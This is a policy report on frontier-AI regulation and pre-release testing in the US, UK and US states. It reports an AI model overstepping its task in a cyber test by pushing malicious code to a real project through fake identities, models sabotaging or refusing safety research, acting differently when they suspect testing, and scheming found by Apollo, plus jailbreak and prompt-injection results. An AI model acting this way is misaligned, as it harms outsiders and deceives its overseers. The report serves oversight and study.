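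This is a good argument for publication, but the law has gaps. A company has to justify only "material" changes, so it might argue that a clarification needs no justification. The 30-day limit also allows a company to lower a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish the change afterwards. And if every large developer makes its promises vaguer, customers who dislike the change have no better alternative.

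A developer can also reveal less by redacting information. The state does not routinely receive the redacted information, so an unjustified redaction could go unnoticed. But a company may not need to redact an embarrassing result, because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments. A short, bland summary also attracts less attention than a heavily redacted one.

Few companies would turn away customers to stay below $500 million in revenue, because they would lose far more in sales than they would spend on compliance. The affiliate rule also prevents a large company from getting under the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The bigger gap is that the threshold leaves out a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales. Such a laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework or summarise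 its risk assessments, and SB 53 would impose no penalty even if it lied about catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they replaced the original compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, and that its fines are lower than lawmakers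 first proposed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

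New York's law may be better at preventing vague promises. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department might be able to specify how precise a framework must be. California's SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules only about which federal incident-reporting rules it will accept in place of its own.

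Illinois passed the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls. The auditor must explain each deviation from the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

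An audit of this kind could have helped settle the Midas Project's complaint, because an outsider with access to OpenAI's records would have checked whether the safeguards existed and whether the framework required them. But the auditor examines the company's compliance and does not grade the model. If a framework contains only vague promises, an auditor can honestly report that the company kept them.

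The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident in the same way.

### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions a late-2025 executive order by President Trump that aimed to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot normally override a state statute without support from Congress, though the president can use one to direct lawsuits or attach conditions to federal money. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 despite strong opposition from the administration.

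Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the three state laws remain law. OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in August that he expected a national law in early 2027 and wanted it to include mandatory safety standards. Such standards would go beyond SB 53, because a developer could break the law even while following its own framework. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, US law would again let developers decide whether to publish a framework.

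## Testing by government institutes before release

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, mostly at the developer's invitation. The developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release, and the institute reports what it finds. Both institutes were testing models before the European Commission gained the right to do so in August 2026, and California's officials still have no such right.

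### Two institutes that cannot compel anyone

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It originated in a 2023 executive order. No statute requires companies to give it their models, so it relies on agreements with individual developers for access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that these early agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

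NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. The figure appears to include tests done after release, and CAISI has published reports on only a few of the evaluations.

CAISI has little money and no settled leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, left after four days; Axios reported that he was pushed out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By late October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it did nearly all of its published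 testing under the name CAISI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025, and a comparison by ABC implies a budget of roughly $80 million. AISI is not a regulator and needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

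Neither institute can block a release by itself, but other officials who read their findings may have more leverage. For example, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only after the US government approved, and Executive Order 14409 sets up a separate, classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

### From hand-over to finding

The developer first decides which version to send. It may be the finished model or an earlier snapshot, since work on a model often continues until shortly before release. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, much like the helpful-only version Anthropic uses in its own tests. AISI can also switch off the separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

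In a typical AISI cyber test, the testers place the model in a cyber range, a simulated network, and tell it to find a protected piece of data. The model works alone over many steps with ordinary software tools. The testers repeat the run several times and count how often the model succeeds, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Biology and chemistry are harder to simulate. In these fields, testers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. There is no settled method for this, and in November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A month earlier, Scale AI had published DualChem, a test of chemistry risk made in partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

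UK AISI also tests how models behave when they work autonomously. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as much harder than measuring capability, because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave given the chance, not just whether it could.

Neither institute appears to have a guaranteed minimum testing period. When the two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

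The findings go to the developer and to other parts of government. In the United States, experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and may join the testing. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, whose results the public is unlikely to see. Once it has the findings, the developer can fix a problem, delay the release, mention the test in its system card or do nothing. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements".

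The tests usually produce a finding, such as "the model completed this simulated attack in six of ten attempts". Neither institute publishes a pass mark or a risk scale, so the developer still decides whether that result puts its model over one of its own thresholds.

### What the published tests found

CAISI could test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without an agreement because anyone can download their weights. In an evaluation published in September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that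 DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered.

The 94% figure matters to a business that wants to build a product on DeepSeek. It is less useful for judging how much danger the model adds, because a determined attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, even if it resists jailbreaks at first. The capability results, where DeepSeek was behind, are better evidence of that danger.

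Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it "a step up over previous frontier models". AISI used two cyber ranges: The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May, a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

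Because the model made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. That uncertainty is tolerable in a test for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can also try ten times. A bigger limitation is that nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the result does not show that the model could break into a company's well-guarded systems.

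*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. The lack of confirmed sabotage is encouraging for these four models in the situations tested, but it can't rule out sabotage by other models or in other situations.

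### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

AISI's most serious finding came incidentally from a July 2026 comparison of a new cyber range with an old one, using seven models and 122 runs. Staff had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both choices were standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. The team found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. It had also used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering the activity and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

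AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. In one case, an agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

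AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. The instructions did not tell the models to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. But Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI has since stopped giving internet access by default and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. It also arranged for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to review the incident.

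Anthropic had released Fable 5, the version of its model for general customers, in June, so this discovery came too late to inform the release.

### What the replays showed

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had submitted the malicious code. On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the submission, added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with as many as 16 such additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

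Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the same situation. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would therefore have been reassured. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They think the most likely cause is training that rewards finishing the task, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

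Of the seven models in the replays, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they told the researchers, when asked separately, that an attack would hurt real people.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasons the models gave for not doing so.

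| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
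| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack.

An official would find it harder to give Mythos 5.1 a single grade because the two experiments support opposite conclusions. The model almost never attacked in the 100 challenges but often did in the replays. The challenges mostly tested whether a model would start an attack, while the replays began with the plan already made and so tested whether it would abandon one.

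Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day AISI published its analysis. It confirms that Mythos 5's actions in nine runs affected real people and organisations, and the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training explains the newer Claude models' restraint. AISI says it cannot tell, because those models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment.

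### The price of goodwill

An institute that embarrasses a developer may not get access to the developer's next model, so it has a reason to soften its findings or keep them private. Open-weight models don't carry this risk, because their developers cannot withdraw access. If this incentive matters, the institutes' harshest public reports should be about open-weight models. CAISI's DeepSeek report fits that prediction, but its harshness also has simpler explanations. DeepSeek's security was worse, and the administration wanted to promote American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to warn against relying on foreign models.

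AISI's conduct over Mythos 5 is evidence to the contrary. Within a week of discovering the attack, AISI named the model and Anthropic, and it later published a long and unflattering study. The two organisations worked closely on the study and agreed that a small number of researchers at each could read the full transcripts. It was perhaps easy for AISI to be frank at that point, because Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents of its own on 31 July, four days before AISI published, and would have looked terrible if it had then withdrawn AISI's access.

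The American institute stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders cannot check its findings. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute from ABC News, which carried the story. No developer appears to have asked the institute to stop publishing, and OpenAI had called for it to get more funding and support.

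The centre's role could also shrink. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the White House has made a voluntary agreement with six frontier developers, and under White House plans the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they choose. This overstates the problem, given what AISI has published. But working with a government institute is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

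### Late models and official-sounding praise

A developer that does cooperate can still influence the result through timing. If it hands over the model a few days before release, the testers can run only short tests, and the launch date is already fixed by the time they find a problem. An early snapshot gives them more time but may be weaker than the model that customers get. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but a newer version finished it about a month later, so anyone still relying on the April result in May would have underestimated the model.

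Either case can arise without bad faith, because developers often finish models late and institutes want early access. A rule that the institute must also test the final version would help, but an institute without legal powers can only ask for such a rule.

"Tested by a government institute" also sounds like approval to a customer who doesn't know that the institute has no pass mark. A company could use the phrase truthfully whatever the test found. Even a worrying result can help sales. AISI's statement that Mythos Preview was a step up in hacking ability is a warning to banks and hospitals, but it also independently confirms what Anthropic was telling buyers about its model. AISI stressed, for instance, that the public could not buy Mythos 5 in the configuration it had tested, but an advertisement can leave out such caveats.

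### Whether findings change a release

The best public evidence that this testing helps is the flaws companies have fixed because of it. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that month that the institutes' attacks on its filters had led it to restructure part of them. These are real improvements, and the companies probably would not have found all the flaws as quickly by themselves.

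Such repairs are also cheap and good for business. A finding that a model is too dangerous to sell would test voluntary cooperation much more. No developer appears to have said publicly that it cancelled or postponed a release because of one of these institutes' results, though some may have done so privately. CAISI's count includes models that were still unreleased in May 2026, but in its announcement NIST did not link their status to the findings.

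This gap remains despite international promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and Google did not sign, although Google DeepMind has an agreement with CAISI.

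## The US designation of covered frontier models under a classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs US agencies to identify "covered frontier models", meaning AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and for defending military networks, decides which models qualify. The process gives a model a grade rather than a finding like those from CAISI's tests. The test and the threshold are classified, unlike the EU's compute threshold, which is public.

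### The text of Section 3

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains the rules. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was very capable in virology but weak at hacking would not qualify. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether each model meets it, and commentators generally assume that the director controls both. Agencies share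 their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners

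Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early so that they can fix their systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic had already done something similar by sharing Mythos Preview with 150 organisations, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

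An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or permits. A developer that releases a covered model without showing it to the government does not violate the order.

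### What a developer can refuse

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said on the day of the signing that developers can decline to join the program but can't decline the label.

This is certainly true of a model already on sale, because the NSA can test it as any customer could. It is less clear for an unreleased model, because if the developer shares nothing, the NSA can only guess from the previous version.

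| Step | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|
| The NSA tests a released model | No |
| The NSA tests an unreleased model | In practice yes, by withholding access |
| The NSA's director labels a model as covered | No |
| The government gets early access to a covered model | Yes |
| The developer and the government choose trusted partners | Yes |

The order gives developers no way to contest the label, and Section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A lawsuit could also fail because US courts generally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and on paper this label has none. By contrast, a company that contests its EU status can see a draft of the decision, respond to it and go to court.

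*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that developers need a written explanation, a defined way out of any restriction and an appeal to another authority. These protections matter because the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June gives developers reason to doubt that the label has no consequences.

### A finished framework that few people have read

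The White House met its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with industry. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right, since there was more than one meeting that day.

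The order classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had by then asked for it to be published. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

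Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. The closed-source condition, which excludes open-weight models, does not appear in the order. Officials asked companies to submit models that were close to release, and a mix of officials rather than a single office would review them. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

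Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff would have limited use of the model while the government examined it. This limit would reduce the danger from unreleased models inside companies, which European law may not cover. It would also give companies a reason not to submit a model, since a company that relied on its newest model to write code could lose much of that help for up to a month.

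It is not publicly known whether any model has gone through the process. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". As Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out, he did not name the companies involved, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. The government had worked with Anthropic on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and with Google on 3.5 Flash Cyber, but this was in June and July, before the framework was finished.

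### Is it licensing in practice?

Those earlier cases are the main evidence that the programme is not voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred "any foreign national", including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls this effectively a blanket ban, since a company can hardly check the nationality of every user of a popular product overnight. The shutdown lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count.

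Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step creates one. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer, and says OpenAI "voluntarily" agreed to limit its release after watching what had happened to its rival. He also worries about favouritism, because a president could secretly hold back one company's model while clearing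 a competitor's, or give one political party early access.

Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration does not appear to have answered Conner directly. Its formal answer is Section 3(c). Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports a broader answer that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave in August. He said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, and that government and companies needed a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information. This is a fair objection to slow rule-making,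 but it does not address Conner's complaint, because flexibility for officials makes their decisions hard for a developer to predict.

The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two named models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog quotes the letter and questions whether access to a model counts as an "export". The requirement came from export law, not Executive Order 14409, so "licensing" describes the order poorly. It better describes developers' position by late June, when they could see that a company releasing a model over the government's objections might lose the right to offer it. However, a normal licence has published conditions, and an applicant who meets them can insist on getting it.

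The completed framework may be an improvement, since a review of at most 30 days is more predictable than an order that arrives three days after a launch. However, De Mooy notes that the order providing for the review does not say when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She proposes that the developer be free to release the model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power. A developer openly declining to take part would be the clearest test of the licensing argument, but none appears to have done so.

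### The NSA as standard-setter, judge and customer

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, no outside expert can notice.

It proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. These centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the first criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

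This would be a clear improvement, although the centres are more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, is a major source of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark was poor.

The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it uses these models itself. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is experimentally using a version of Mythos to test American military networks and evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The government can ask to see covered models early, so labelling more models as covered could give the NSA more tools sooner. But few organisations know more about what makes a hacking tool dangerous, and a civilian agency would probably need the NSA's help.

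Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, argues that people should be able to see and question that oversight. But the order has coincided with reports, cited in a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

### What a hidden threshold achieves

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. If the published threshold were five successes in ten known simulated attacks, a developer whose model succeeded in five could train it to fail one of them without reducing its general hacking ability. Publishing the tasks would also show foreign spies which attacks worry the United States most, and the answers would soon end up in training data.

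The protection is incomplete, because developers can ask whether a model is covered. If the threshold lies on a scale from 0 to 100, and a developer's own tests rank models much as the NSA's do, the developer could submit a version near the midpoint of the possible range each time. Each yes-or-no answer would halve that range, so seven answers would locate the threshold to within one point. Asking for nearly finished models limits this, because a developer has few of them. A company that releases often would still learn more than one that releases once a year.

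Secrecy also removes a way of finding mistakes. When Hobbhahn and colleagues published their capability scores, readers could see that DeepSeek-R1 had done badly because it ran out of tokens. If the NSA's benchmark had the same fault, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and no outsider would know. Aya Ibrahim similarly complains in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks.

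The August briefing could give developers who attended it a competitive advantage. Suppose two developers both plan to give a model with strong hacking skills to their first partners on 1 March. The first attended the briefing and knows that the government wants a nearly finished model, secure storage and access logs. It has everything ready by 30 January, so a full 30-day review ends on time. The second knows only the text of the order. On 20 February, with its launch already booked, it learns that its model is covered. It can go ahead and risk the government's displeasure, or submit the model and wait until 22 March, three weeks after its rival, or longer if it still has to set up secure storage.

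If the threshold had been a public number, both companies could have tested their models against it in December and planned accordingly. A compute threshold like the EU's would have let them know before training began whether their models would be covered. But either company could also have kept its model just below the threshold.

In this example, neither developer has seen the threshold, so the second loses three weeks mainly because it does not know the procedure. The arguments for keeping the threshold secret do not justify withholding the framework, which is not classified. The White House could publish the framework and keep the benchmark secret. Newcomers could then plan for a review, and it would be no easier for anyone to tune a model to the test.

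De Mooy also proposes publishing part of the threshold. US export controls have long had public limits, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests, so that developers would know to expect a review. Developers could game this screen in the same way as the EU's threshold, so officials would also need to be able to examine models below it.

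### Leaving the programme by releasing more

Under the leaked definition, publishing a model's weights is a simpler way to avoid designation than tuning the model. The framework excludes open models regardless of their hacking ability, even though they are harder to control because nobody can recall the copies. Few companies would release the weights of a valuable closed model just to avoid a month's review, but a company already undecided about releasing them would have another reason to do so.

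There is a case for excluding open models. Cairncross wants American open models to spread around the world, and the government can test an open model after release without anyone's permission. A voluntary programme would also do little about Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. This last argument is weaker as an explanation for leaving out American models.

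Some companies may want their models to be covered. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Developers could use a completed 30-day review as advertising, as they could CAISI's tests, regardless of what the government found. A developer could also suggest its largest customers as trusted partners, since there are no public criteria for choosing them.

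The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for hackers.

### Sharing models with foreign evaluators

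Section 3 does not mention foreign governments. It gives the US government 30 days of access before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as an exclusive American preview. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

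The administration briefly tried to limit sharing in the autumn. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, on the grounds that "they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn a request to developers not to share new models with the institute before release. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is not known whether the request was part of the framework, and on 13 October Conner still listed foreign sharing among the open questions.

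American developers can therefore apparently give the British institute early access again, but only with the administration's goodwill. Export controls are a stronger barrier than a request. As worded, the June controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have shut out the institute's foreign staff too. According to one disputed account, the controls were imposed because Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission.

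The order of testing also matters because British testers might have only a few days before the launch if they had to wait for a 30-day American review of a nearly finished model. A problem like Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project could again be discovered too late.

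## Independent evaluators: who pays them, what they see and what they publish

Private organisations also judge frontier models and the companies that build them. They cannot force a developer to cooperate, so what they can see and publish depends largely on what the developer agrees to.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, tests models and helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1. A developer can also run such a test itself, in which case the outside evaluator only supplies the questions. Some evaluators also give advice. In 2025 Apollo Research found so much scheming and deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version.

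METR also tests models, but much of its recent work is reviewing developers' claims about risk. The Future of Life Institute grades companies mostly on what they publish and what they tell it, so it needs no access to their systems.

### METR's review of the August risk report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of eight claims to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, and that the misbehaviour it knows about would cause little harm. It also argues that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of what remained.

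Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that conclusion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

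Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt is the most damaging. Suppose a method yields "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 54% confident that the risk is low after seeing that result. The result may be correct, but it provides almost no evidence that the risk is low.

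UK AISI has pointed out that capability is also easier to check than alignment. A model's limited ability is therefore a stronger reason for a low grade than its good behaviour in tests.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, which scans records of what Anthropic's models have done inside the company and blocks some actions before they happen. Jurkovic and colleagues came to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether METR's opinion fell far enough.

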